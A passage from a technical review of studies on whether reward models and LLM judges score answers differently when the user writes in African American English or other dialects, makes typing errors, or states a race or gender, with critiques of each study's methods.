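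The language model that a reward model starts from may matter too. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) built two of the reward models on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. One started from the base version, which has only learned to continue text, and the other from the instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions. The reward model built on the base version scored correct answers 0.41 points higher after mainstream questions, while the one built on the instruct version scored them 0.19 points lower. Yang presents this as instruction tuning reversing the bias, but these are two separate reward models, not one model before and after tuning, and AI2's 70B model, which also started from an instruct version, has almost no gap. The comparison does show that the gap in one reward model is a poor guide to the gap in a closely related one.

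Yang scored only one answer per problem, so the test can detect changes in scores but not in how answers rank. It therefore can't show whether dialect would affect GRPO or best-of-n selection, which depend only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Yang's main experiments set the problems as multiple-choice questions, so the wrong options needed to test rankings already exist.

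The casual tone of many AAE versions could also affect the scores. Yang reworded some of the instructions that came with the problems, which may have made the framing more alike. Yang also corrected grammar and capitalization in the mainstream originals, which may have made them tidier than the AAE versions. Averaging over hundreds of problems removes random effects of wording, but not the effect of a tone that most of the AAE versions share.

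A separate test of single words gave a different result. The prompt was always "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The answer was a word or fragment that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" or "lil", or only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" or "regardless". On average, the dialect items scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. The difference was 0.24 for AAE, 0.40 for Singaporean English and only 0.03 for Indian English. This is evidence against the idea that reward models penalize dialect vocabulary wherever it appears. But it is weak evidence about dialect speakers, because the dialect was in the answer rather than the user's prompt, and neither "Calculate" nor "regardless" is a sensible reply to the question.

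### Misreading the question, or marking down the writing

A reward model could give a correct answer a lower score for two reasons. It may misread the question, so that the correct answer looks wrong, or it may read the question correctly but have learned to give lower scores after this kind of writing. The fix for misreading is a model that handles dialect better, and the fix for a learned penalty is better preference data.

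Scores for wrong answers would help show whether a reward model misinterprets the question or penalizes the user's writing in general. If it misinterprets the question, it will be worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the correct answer's lead should shrink. A general penalty would lower both scores together. Without scores for wrong answers, the evidence is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that language models misread questions written in AAE. Yang had eight models solve the ReDial problems, and each averaged lower on the AAE problems both with and without step-by-step reasoning, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the mainstream problems and 88.0% of the AAE ones. Without it, the model solved 63.3% and 59.6%, respectively. Developers build reward models from language models, so reward models probably misread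 some dialect questions too.

The reward gaps don't follow the losses in accuracy, however. Skywork built one of its reward models on Llama 8B and another on Qwen 8B, and Yang tested both underlying models as problem solvers. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama lost 5.7 points of accuracy on AAE and Qwen lost 1.5. If misreading caused the reward gaps, the Llama reward model should penalize correct answers more after AAE than the Qwen reward model does. Instead, the Llama reward model scored them 0.22 points higher after AAE, while the Qwen reward model scored them 0.48 points lower. Llama 8B also lost the most accuracy in mathematics, falling from 88.3% to 77.0%, but the pooled reward gap in mathematics was close to zero. This comparison covers only two models, and a general shift in a model's scores could hide the effect of misreading, but misreading alone is unlikely to explain gaps that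 change sign between models.

Yang also argues that models recognise the matched texts as having the same meaning. In the embedding test described earlier, the AAE tweets were closer to their mainstream rewrites than translations of those rewrites into six other languages were. But this is weak evidence about how a reward model processes a problem, because the embedding model is a different model and Yang used it on tweets and rule-converted sentences, not on ReDial. Similarity is also a poor guide to performance. Translating the ReDial problems reduced the models' accuracy much less than rewriting them in AAE did, even though translations were further from the original in the embedding test.

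A third possibility is that reward models respond to how unusual the text is, regardless of its meaning. Yang calculated how training on each version of a problem would change the parameters of nine base language models. The changes from the mainstream and AAE versions of a problem had a similarity of 0.35, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The similarity was 0.57 for two unrelated mainstream problems, perhaps because they share a style. It was 0.36 between a mainstream problem and a copy with 15% of its characters deleted, and 0.50 when 5% were replaced at random instead. By this measure, AAE differs from mainstream English about as much as badly damaged text does. The similarity between mainstream and AAE versions was 0.35 both for problems the models solved correctly in both versions and for the rest, so this difference doesn't seem to depend on whether the models understood the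 text.

AAE lowered accuracy on the ReDial problems much more than typing noise did, even though the noise made the text almost as hard to predict word by word. The way models split unfamiliar spellings into pieces doesn't fully explain the drop either. When Yang made nine models read every problem one character at a time, the accuracy gap between AAE and standard English widened in five and narrowed in four.

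In the same nine models, a simple classifier could tell the AAE version from the mainstream one more than 99% of the time from the model's internal state at the point of answering. A reward model built on such a model would have the information it needs to score the two versions differently, even if it interpreted both correctly.

### Typing errors and other clutter in the prompt

Zang and colleagues measured the gap between two answers to the same prompt, which Yang's test leaves out. They tested 26 models, most of them conventional reward models, on RM-Bench, which gives a better and a worse answer for each prompt. For each prompt, they calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins, which they call the model's confidence, before and after altering the text. A prompt-wide shift cancels out of this probability, so a change in confidence is a ranking change as defined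 earlier, even if the better answer stays ahead.

They made five kinds of change to the prompt and five to the answers. The typing errors alter only the prompt. In the appendix example, a question about a showerhead has "telJ" for "tell" and "cean" for "clean". On the benchmark's chat prompts, such errors significantly lowered the confidence of 11 of the 26 models, with effect sizes from 0.20 to 0.39. An effect size here is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so it doesn't show how often the errors made the worse answer score higher than the better one.

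| Change | Altered text | Models with a significant drop, of 26 | Their effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 | 0.20–0.39 |
| Meaningless web link added | Prompt | 13 | 0.21–0.53 |
| Meaningless username added | Prompt | 12 | 0.15–0.51 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Translation | Answers | 22 | 0.14–0.74 |
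| Synonyms | Answers | 20 | 0.11–0.45 |
| Translation with more structure | Answers | 11 | 0.17–0.70 |
| Structured layout | Answers | 9 | 0.16–0.91 |
| Greater length | Answers | 4 | 0.16–0.77 |

Adding a meaningless link after a correctly spelled question did at least as much damage as typing errors. Many of these models seem to become less certain when a prompt contains any clutter, even when the question is just as easy to understand. This is another reason to compare any dialect effect with the effects of other prompt changes.

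Zang and colleagues conclude that changes to an answer's style are a greater risk than noise in the prompt. They found significant drops in 66 of 130 tests that altered the answer and in 41 of 130 that altered the prompt. But the altered answers did not always keep their content. In one appendix example, lengthening a correct solution changed its final answer from Tuesday to Wednesday, which is wrong. A reward model should score such an answer lower, so the figures for answers may overstate the effect of style alone.

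The effect of typing errors varied with the kind of prompt. They significantly lowered the confidence of 4 of the 26 models on programming prompts and 7 on mathematics prompts. On safety prompts, they did so for 17 models where the better answer helps the user and 11 where it refuses, with effect sizes of up to 0.56 and 0.60 respectively. The chat result was fairly similar on a second benchmark, RewardBench, where 9 models lost confidence significantly, including 7 of the 11 affected in the original chat test. The results for longer answers were much less stable, with 4 models affected on one benchmark and 20 on the other.

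Three of Skywork's reward models appear in both this study and Yang's. The Qwen 8B model, which had the largest gap in favour of mainstream questions, showed no significant loss of confidence on chat prompts with typing errors (an effect size of 0.05). The Llama 8B model, which scored answers higher after AAE, did show a significant loss (0.27). The Gemma 27B model showed no significant change in either test. The two studies used different prompts, and typing errors are not dialect. Even so, a model's average gap may be a poor guide to whether its comparisons between answers stay stable when the user's writing changes.

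Typing errors are also a poor substitute for low-literacy spelling. Someone who writes "sistar" is spelling by sound, and a reader can usually recover the word by saying it aloud. A typing error such as "telJ" for "tell" doesn't reflect how the word sounds. Neither test included phonetic spelling or learner's English, so their results may not apply to people who write in those ways.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's loss of confidence affects the policies trained with it. They picked five reward models that had done well in their chat tests and five that had done badly. With each, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, to train one policy on clean text and another on altered text. All 20 policies started from the same Llama model. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to judge logic, accuracy and depth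 and to ignore style. The more confidence a reward model had lost in the chat tests, the less often its altered-text policy won, with a rank correlation of −0.881 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The change in the reward models' accuracy, a more common measure of robustness, had a much weaker correlation with the win rate (−0.261, which could be chance).

The altered training both added noise to the prompts and steered the policy towards answers with the altered styles, so this is not evidence that typing errors in users' prompts damage the trained model. The reward models were more sensitive to changes in style than to noise, and a policy could have done worse entirely because of the answers. Separating the two effects would take a third policy for each reward model, trained with noisy prompts and ordinary answers. Choosing five good and five bad reward models also tends to produce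 a stronger correlation than choosing ten at random. The researchers audited the reward models and trained the policies on the same chat data, so the result may not hold for other prompts.

The effect on training could also depend on the method. If typing errors shrink every gap between answers' scores by the same proportion, GRPO restores the gaps when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. PPO as usually applied doesn't do this, so the policy could learn less from the smaller gaps.

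### When the prompt states a race or gender

Demir and colleagues tested whether scores depend on a person's group without changing how the question is written. They used the 1,737 pairs of prompts that they had labelled invariant because both versions call for the same advice. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the answers that needed no word changes to suit the other group, and had Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B score each one under both prompts.

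The same answer scored 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", and by the same amount when it said "male" instead of "female". The "white" version scored higher in 69% of race comparisons, and the "male" version in 74% of gender comparisons. The question is equally clear in both versions, so misreading is an unlikely cause. At least for this reward model, mentioning someone's group is enough to change the score of an answer that should not depend on it.

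The test also separates a prompt-wide shift from a ranking change, because it used answers written for both versions of each prompt. Answers written for the white version scored 0.33 points higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and answers written for the black version scored 0.15 points higher. A pure shift would have raised both sets equally. The average of the two gains, 0.24, is the shift shared by all answers, which has no effect under GRPO. The rest is a bonus of about 0.09 points that an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the gains were 0.38 and 0.09, so the bonus was about 0.15.

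These bonuses change rankings, but only slightly. Suppose two answers, one written for the white version of the prompt and one for the black version, score equally under the black version. Under the white version, the answer written for it would lead by about 0.18 points on average, which corresponds to a 54% chance of being preferred. But GRPO can amplify small leads, so the policy could still learn to write differently for the two groups.

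Yang tested the same reward model, and both studies report scores on the model's own scale. The model scored correct answers 0.48 points higher after a question in mainstream English than after one in AAE, which is twice the shift for stated race. The comparison is rough because Yang used reasoning problems with reference answers, while Demir and colleagues used everyday and medical requests. The effects of race and misreading may not simply add together, and the model may not associate the ReDial problems with black speakers at all, so the comparison doesn't show that each accounts for half of the dialect gap.

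Demir and colleagues also report that an earlier study, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* by Kumar and colleagues (2025), found that reward models' preferences changed when a statement such as "I am a woman." came before otherwise identical answers. This is further evidence that stated identity affects reward models' preferences. But this description implies that the statement was part of the answer. If so, the study did not isolate the effect of what the user writes.

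There are good reasons to expect reward models to respond differently to stated identity and to dialect. Training a model to treat named groups alike may have no effect when the only clue to the user's group is how they write. Yang cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can show covert prejudice against AAE without any overt prejudice. If reward models behave in the same way, a test that names the user's race would miss most of the problem. Such a test could also find an effect that dialect doesn't have, because the word "black" in a prompt may lead a reward model to favour answers tailored to black people, while a maths problem written in AAE may not.

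Changing the dialect also alters much more of the text than replacing "black" with "white", which changes one word. An AAE version of a problem can differ in grammar, spelling, vocabulary and length, any of which might affect the score. The two cues also affect different people. AAE speakers reveal their dialect in almost every message, usually without meaning to, but a black user who writes in mainstream English and never mentions race gives the reward model neither cue.

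## Tests in which the answer is in dialect too

In the best-known study of dialect in reward models, Mire and colleagues rewrote the answers as well as the questions. They tested whether reward models pick the better of two answers less often when the question and both answers are in African American English (AAE), whether the models score AAE text lower than mainstream text, and whether they prefer answers in the user's dialect. The three results differ in strength, and none of them isolates the effect of the user's writing, because the answers were rewritten too.

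### Accuracy when everything is rewritten

The tests used the 1,843 rule-converted prompts and answers described earlier. Mire and colleagues started with 2,985 examples from the RewardBench benchmark and removed those that GPT-4o identified as containing code, because rewriting a programming keyword would break the program.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten examples. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4, and for 12 of the models it was larger than chance would explain. The most accurate model, InternLM2 20B, fell from 89% to 85%.

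This result is often taken to be about dialect speakers, but the change in the better answer's lead has two parts. Let the subscripts W and A mark mainstream and AAE versions, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. Adding and subtracting the scores of the mainstream answers after the AAE prompt gives:

prompt part = [r(x_A, y⁺_W) − r(x_A, y⁻_W)] − [r(x_W, y⁺_W) − r(x_W, y⁻_W)]

answer part = [r(x_A, y⁺_A) − r(x_A, y⁺_W)] − [r(x_A, y⁻_A) − r(x_A, y⁻_W)]

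Only the prompt part measures the effect of the user's writing. The answer part measures whether converting the answers to AAE lowers the better one's score more than the worse one's. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the AAE prompt changes neither score, and the conversion garbles only the better answer, lowering its score by 1.3 points. The scores are now 0.7 and 1.0, so the model counts as wrong on an AAE example even though the user's dialect had no effect on its scores.

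Mire and colleagues also assumed that the answer labeled better before the rewriting was still better after it, and they checked this only informally. The assumption is fair for real AAE but less so for text with words like "intuprite" and "ufenize", since a rater might reasonably prefer a short clear answer to a fuller one that is hard to read.

In each of the eight failures printed in the paper, a reward model chose correctly between the mainstream answers but wrongly between the same answers rewritten in dialect.

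| Request | User's text | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner's iPhone PIN | Rewritten | Long refusal, rewritten | "1234", unchanged |
| What identity theft is | Rewritten | Long explanation, rewritten | Short refusal, one word altered |
| A poem on why women are inferior | One word respelled | Refusal, rewritten | The poem, rewritten |
| How to kill a disliked person | One word respelled | Refusal, rewritten | Instructions, rewritten |
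| How to "kill the lights" | Unchanged | Instructions, rewritten | Refusal, rewritten |
| 45 divided by 9 | Unchanged | Correct sentence, rewritten | "22.5", unchanged |
| Reading a blood test | Unchanged | Offer of help with a caution, rewritten | Offer without the caution, rewritten |
| Where to euthanize a sick dog | Unchanged | Sympathetic refusal, rewritten | Short refusal, unchanged |

In the PIN example, the reward model scored "1234" above the refusal. The user's dialect could be the reason, but the refusal had also changed, and now described the PIN as information that should be known only "to deh owner of deh device". The worse answer, "1234", contained no words, so the change to dialect could not garble it.

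The user's writing can't explain the blood-test or sick-dog failures, because the prompt was the same both times. In the blood-test example, after the conversion, the reward model scored an answer that only asked for the results higher than one that also recommended a healthcare professional. The conversion had damaged both answers, but the second was longer and contained more mangled words. In the sick-dog example, both answers are refusals. The better one expresses some sympathy and mentions a vet, but the model switched to scoring the other higher, a one-line refusal that the software had not changed.

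Four of the eight prompts were unchanged, and in four examples the worse answer had at most one word changed. In the division example, which is the clearest, the correct answer had become "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", without the "is" that separates the question from its result. Mire and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the proportions may be different in the full set. But the cases give good reason to think that changes to the answers account for much of the 4-point drop.

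### Scores for mainstream and AAE text

In the second experiment, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of mainstream texts with those of their AAE versions, regardless of which answer was better. On the RewardBench texts, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. However, one would expect the same result if the models simply gave lower scores to garbled English.

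The same experiment gave a very different result on text written by people. It used 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, from the two human-rewritten collections described earlier. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no clear difference. Effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAE. The three strongest preferences for AAE came from models trained with DPO. A DPO score is a sum over every token in a text, so differences in length between the two versions may have affected these models' scores.

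Neither set of texts settles whether reward models penalize AAE in general. The tweets are authentic, but the models scored them after a blank prompt, which is nothing like their normal input. The RewardBench texts are real answers, but their AAE is poor. Still, a general penalty should have lowered the scores of the AAE tweets too, and for most of the models it didn't. In Yang's test of single words, dialect vocabulary scored slightly higher than mainstream vocabulary, which is also evidence against a general penalty.

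Mire and colleagues also tested whether texts that resemble AAE more closely get lower scores, using software to estimate the resemblance. Among the human-written texts, the correlation was negative for nine models and positive for eight, ranging from −0.32 to 0.38. They take the nine negative correlations as partial support for the RewardBench result. This evidence is weaker than the paired comparison because it compares tweets on different subjects, so a tweet may score low because of its content.

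### Whether the preference depends on the prompt

The third experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of the user's writing. Mire and colleagues scored both mainstream and AAE answers after AAE prompts and after mainstream prompts. If reward models favoured answers in the user's own dialect, they would prefer AAE answers after AAE prompts, but all 17 models still preferred the mainstream answers, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 (the paper prints these as negative numbers). After mainstream prompts, the effect sizes were 0.39 to 0.96.

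For 13 of the 17 models, the preference for mainstream answers was slightly weaker when the prompt was in AAE. It was equal for two and stronger for two. The differences were small, at most 0.11, but consistent. All 12 conventional reward models had a weaker preference after AAE prompts, and the four exceptions were all DPO models. This could mean that reward models adjust slightly to the user's dialect.

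The published figures can't establish that, because each effect size is divided by its own standard deviation. Suppose mainstream answers lead by an average of 1.0 point after both kinds of prompt. If the standard deviation is 1.25 after mainstream prompts and 1.43 after AAE ones, the effect sizes are 0.80 and 0.70. The preference would look weaker after AAE prompts even though the average lead was the same.

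A proper test would take the difference of the differences for each example, in points, and then average it:

matching bonus = [r(x_A, y_A) − r(x_A, y_W)] − [r(x_W, y_A) − r(x_W, y_W)]

A positive value means that an AAE answer does better, relative to the mainstream one, when the user writes in AAE. If a prompt raises or lowers the scores of both answers equally, that shift cancels within each bracket. The same garbled answer appears in both brackets, so a fixed penalty for garbled wording cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The measure would therefore work reasonably well even with flawed conversions.

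Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced this measure in *Answering in the User's Variety* and applied it to DPO training. They studied ten families of open models whose developers had released every training stage, and wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English. For each request, they compared a reply that follows the user's grammar with one in mainstream English. For example, one AAE request mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", and the two replies use "who keep dragging you" and "who keeps dragging you". Instead of a reward, they used the change during DPO in each reply's average log-probability per token (tokens are the pieces into which the model splits text).

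The matching bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten families, between −0.009 and −0.026 per token. In those families, DPO had made an AAE reply less attractive for a user writing in AAE than for one writing in mainstream English. This is the opposite of what Mire and colleagues' effect sizes suggest for conventional reward models. It is more consistent with their results for DPO models, and Tülu 2 7B, which is in both studies, shows an effect in the same direction in each. The tenth family was a large exception, with a positive bonus of 0.020. Kou and colleagues call the measure a diagnostic of the training update, not a recovered reward.

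The scores that Mire and colleagues produced could also show whether the user's writing changes the score of an identical answer. The third experiment scored mainstream answers after both versions of the prompt. Subtracting one score from the other, separately for the better and the worse answer, would distinguish a shift in both answers' scores from a change in their ranking. The paper doesn't report these differences, but they would be easy to add because the code is public and Mire and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments takes fewer than 50 hours on a graphics processor.

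Anyone who does this should leave out the prompts that the software didn't alter. Even the altered ones may be a mild test, since the average prompt's estimated resemblance to AAE rose only from 0.12 to 0.15, still far below that of real AAE tweets.

### Whether an answer should follow the user's dialect

A reward model that prefers mainstream answers to AAE questions is making an error only if an answer in AAE would have served the user better. Mire and colleagues argue that this preference gives the chatbot an implicitly white persona, and that leaving AAE out of these systems erases the dialect by treating it as deficient and marginal. Always answering AAE speakers in mainstream English suggests to them that their dialect doesn't belong in serious technology, even if every answer is correct. But Mire and colleagues also warn that a chatbot using AAE could amount to appropriation, and they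 want AAE speakers to decide whether it should.

The dialect speakers asked so far mostly don't want written answers in dialect. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude and Llama convert a chatbot's side of 100 conversations into light, medium and heavy AAE. Twelve university students who regularly use AAE rated the mainstream version highest on every quality, including warmth and similarity to themselves. Its advantage was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. Heavy AAE, which averaged more than three respellings per turn to imitate pronunciation, did worst. Raters also remarked that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the intended speaker was a middle-aged woman.

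The results were different for speech, when eight raters heard the chatbot with an African American voice. The best version combined that voice with mainstream wording. It beat the baseline, a standard American voice, on ease of communication, similarity to the rater, willingness to use the chatbot and other measures. Light AAE in the African American voice also beat the baseline on some of these measures. So the raters did not object to every sign of a shared background, and some of the dislike of the written version may come from the odd spelling.

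Only the chatbot's turns were in AAE, which limits the study more here than its size does. The raters read conversations in which someone else wrote in mainstream English and the chatbot replied in dialect. A dialect reply may seem less strange to a person who has just written in AAE.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 498 AAE speakers. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One simulated assistant offered suggestions in AAE and another in mainstream English, and participants could accept a suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They accepted more suggestions from the mainstream assistant, trusted it more, found it less frustrating and preferred it overall. The researchers had predicted the reverse. But people may well associate mainstream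 English with competence in a quiz about facts, and participants only accepted or declined suggestions and did not write to the assistant in their own dialect.

Whether people want replies in dialect seems to depend on the setting. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven uses of language models. Most answers favoured either mainstream English or a switch that the user controls. Participants leaned towards mainstream English for formal uses like email and were more open to AAE in casual ones. They found automatic detection of the user's dialect more acceptable for text messages than for other uses. A separate group of 228 Black Americans judged AAE written by three language models to be about as authentic as transcribed speech and mostly not mocking, though they slightly agreed that Llama's continuations of tweets were mocking.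 Poor imitation is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for preferring mainstream replies.

People also distinguish between what a chatbot should understand and what it should write. Oh and colleagues consulted language experts on other varieties of English. The experts all said that users often add the filler "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", and that a model shouldn't use it.

On this evidence, a reward model that prefers mainstream answers by default is roughly in line with what many AAE speakers say they want. The preference becomes an error when someone asks for a reply in AAE and the reward model still scores the mainstream one higher, because training will then push the policy to ignore the request. Mire and colleagues did not test this in any of their three experiments. The models Kou and colleagues tested could still reply in AAE on request after DPO. OLMo 2 7B used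 AAE features at 57% of their natural rate when asked to reply in the user's variety, compared with 1% by default.

Current chatbots don't quite treat all varieties of English alike, as they would if they answered everyone in mainstream American English. Kou and colleagues found that five deployed chatbots picked up some of a user's British spelling but almost none of a user's AAE. In all ten model families, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, once they adjusted for how likely each reply was beforehand. They chose this test after seeing some of the data. Their preregistered analysis pointed the same way in nine families but was conclusive in only two. Stigma may not be the only reason for the gap, because spelling "colour" with a "u" is a smaller change than adopting another grammar.

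Rewarding dialect replies directly is a crude remedy. Kou and colleagues added preference pairs to DPO in which the AAE or Singlish reply always won. Results on the features held back for testing did not change until these pairs made up a third of the data, and by then the model also used dialect in replies to people who had written in mainstream English. They avoided this by using pairs that also penalized too much dialect, and any dialect in replies to mainstream English users.

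### Continuing the user's own text

The case for matching the user's dialect is much stronger when a model finishes the user's own text, as in autocomplete, because the words will go out under the user's name and switching to mainstream English halfway through replaces that person's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on this task, using 17,479 real AAE tweets, each with a mainstream translation by a Gemini model. The researchers cut every tweet in two and measured how well the models predicted each version of the second half. For example, they compared "Imma stay in my room" with "I'm going to stay in my room" as continuations of "But I ain't doing no dishes".

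The mainstream continuation was more predictable for all six models, even after an AAE beginning. This is partly because AAE spellings are rarer in print, which makes them harder to predict after any beginning. The log-probability score, the paper's main measure, doesn't remove this effect because it adds mainstream text's advantage after AAE beginnings to its advantage after mainstream ones, whereas the matching bonus subtracts one from the other. A model's score could therefore count as biased even if AAE were slightly more predictable after AAE beginnings, as long as mainstream text were much more predictable after mainstream ones.

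The researchers also asked the models which continuation was better, a task much like that of a pairwise LLM judge. After an AAE beginning, four models chose the mainstream version 55% to 70% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose each version half the time, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time. The results varied with the tweets used and where they were cut. On a separate set of 2,000 tweets, Gemma 3 chose AAE only 43% of the time. When the researchers cut each tweet at its midpoint instead of at a break in meaning, Phi-4 went from choosing AAE 40% of the time to 60%. They attributed this to words missing or repeated where the AAE beginning met the mainstream continuation, which gave models a reason unrelated to dialect to avoid the mainstream version.

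The most reliable result comes from human ratings. The researchers shifted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with AAE, without retraining them, and had three AAE speakers compare continuations of 200 tweets written with and without the shift. The speakers, who belonged to the research team but didn't know which version was which, thought the shifted version matched the writer's dialect better in 73% of judgments and the original in 10%. They also found the shifted version more natural, and flagged exaggerated AAE in 5% of the shifted continuations and 35% of the originals. The unaltered models therefore both slipped into mainstream English and often exaggerated the dialect when they attempted it.

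## Whether LLM judges are swayed by how the user writes

An LLM judge grades answers according to plain-language instructions, so a developer can tell it to reward accuracy and ignore style. But the judge must also read the user's question to determine what a good answer would contain, so the user's wording can affect the grade even if the instructions never mention it.

### How wording could affect a grade

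The judge may misread the question, and some grading prompts make this especially harmful. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces the prompt used by *Arena-Hard Auto*, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers in pairs. The prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the two it is comparing. A judge that misunderstands "He been ate" will write a wrong answer and may then mark down the correct one for disagreeing with it. The prompt also instructs the judge to treat asking for clarification as more helpful than guessing when a question is ambiguous, so a judge that finds dialect ambiguous could prefer an answer that asks the user to rephrase.

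Language models misread dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions they had already answered correctly in mainstream English. When the questions were reworded in other varieties, such as Singaporean English and African American English (AAE), accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one benchmark and by 7 to 20 on another. These figures overstate the effect of dialect, because any rewording of questions the models had all answered correctly could lower accuracy but not raise it.

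The judge may also infer who is asking. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing changed models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models answered less accurately, and withheld information more often, when a short biography presented the user as poorly educated or weak in English. These models were answering questions rather than grading, but a judge is the same kind of model and might favor simpler or more cautious answers for such a user.

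Finally, an untidy question could lower the answer's grade without any misreading or guessing, much as messy handwriting can lower the mark for a good essay. The judge's written reasons may not reveal this. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled texts with their authors' educational status and found that the labels changed judges' preferences, although most judges rarely mentioned them. The labels described the author of the text being judged, not the person who asked for it. Still, the finding shows that spelling may affect a grade even if the judge's explanation never mentions it, so the omission is poor evidence that the user's spelling had no effect.

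Pointwise judging is vulnerable to more of these effects than pairwise judging. A shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally changes pointwise grades but cancels out when a judge compares two answers. However, a pairwise judge that misreads the question may still choose the answer that fits its misreading. A slight change can also reverse the verdict when two answers are almost equally good.

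### No direct test of dialect or spelling

No published study seems to have tested whether an LLM judge grades the same answer differently when only the dialect, spelling or grammar of the user's question changes. Tests of judges usually change something else. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) paraphrases, reformats, lengthens and shortens the response. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) added typing errors to students' answers, which made the grading less accurate, though substituting synonyms reduced accuracy more. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) changed the order of the answers and the grading rubric, but not the question.

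A few studies vary the user's side of the conversation, but none isolates the judge. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) put 70 questions, written at different levels of formality, to an AI research assistant and had a judge grade the replies. It found no strong evidence that formality affected the grades. But the assistant wrote a new reply each time, and after the researchers removed nine failed runs, three of the graded qualities scored at the top of the scale at every level of formality. The test could therefore have missed a mild bias against informal questions in the judge.

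*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) kept the answer fixed. A line in the prompt described the user, and the model judged whether the user's choice in a multiple-choice test was correct. Because the answer was the user's own, any difference in its judgments would reflect how far the model trusts that person's work, not how it grades a chatbot's reply to them.

The largest study of learner's English deliberately hid the learner's wording from the judge. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of fluency. One of the least fluent translations begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". They gave 5,000 such prompts to 34 open models, and a judge graded each reply from 1 to 5. The judge saw a clean translation of the original request instead of the prompt that the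 model had answered.

Replies to more fluent prompts still scored higher, even though the judge never saw the learner's wording and so can't have been reacting to mistakes in it. A one-point rise on a four-point scale for content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics (spelling and punctuation) was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the grade. Some of the difference may come from prompts whose meaning changed in translation, although human raters gave a sample of them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. Learners may therefore get lower average grades because the replies they receive are worse, so a gap between user groups doesn't by itself show that the judge is biased. Grading the 34 models' replies again with the learner's wording visible would show how much the judge adds to the gap, but Zhou, Lin and Jurgens did not do this.

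### When the language changes

Researchers have studied LLM judges across languages more than across dialects, though still not much. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges in a large archive of language-technology research. Only 33 used judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data, and many of those relied on a single judge.

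Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four LLM judges and four reward models score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The judges' average grades differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest grades, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. English had the lowest average score from the reward models and was among the three lowest-scoring languages in every test of two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. For those two judges, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 points.

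The ranking of the answers changed much less between languages than their scores did. The evaluators' pairwise accuracy, or how often they picked the better of two answers, was usually above 90%. But when the same score cut-off was applied to every language, the share of answers the reward models accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. A developer who checked only pairwise accuracy would have missed these gaps.

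The evaluators here judged the answer, but the question, the answer and the judges' grading instructions were all in the new language, so we can't attribute the half-point difference to the question. The difference also conflicts with some earlier evidence. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which pointwise judges gave lower scores to text in languages with less training data. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found that judgments of parallel texts were inconsistent across languages, most of all in those with less training data. On this evidence, unfamiliar writing can change a judge's grade, but we can't assume the grade will be lower.

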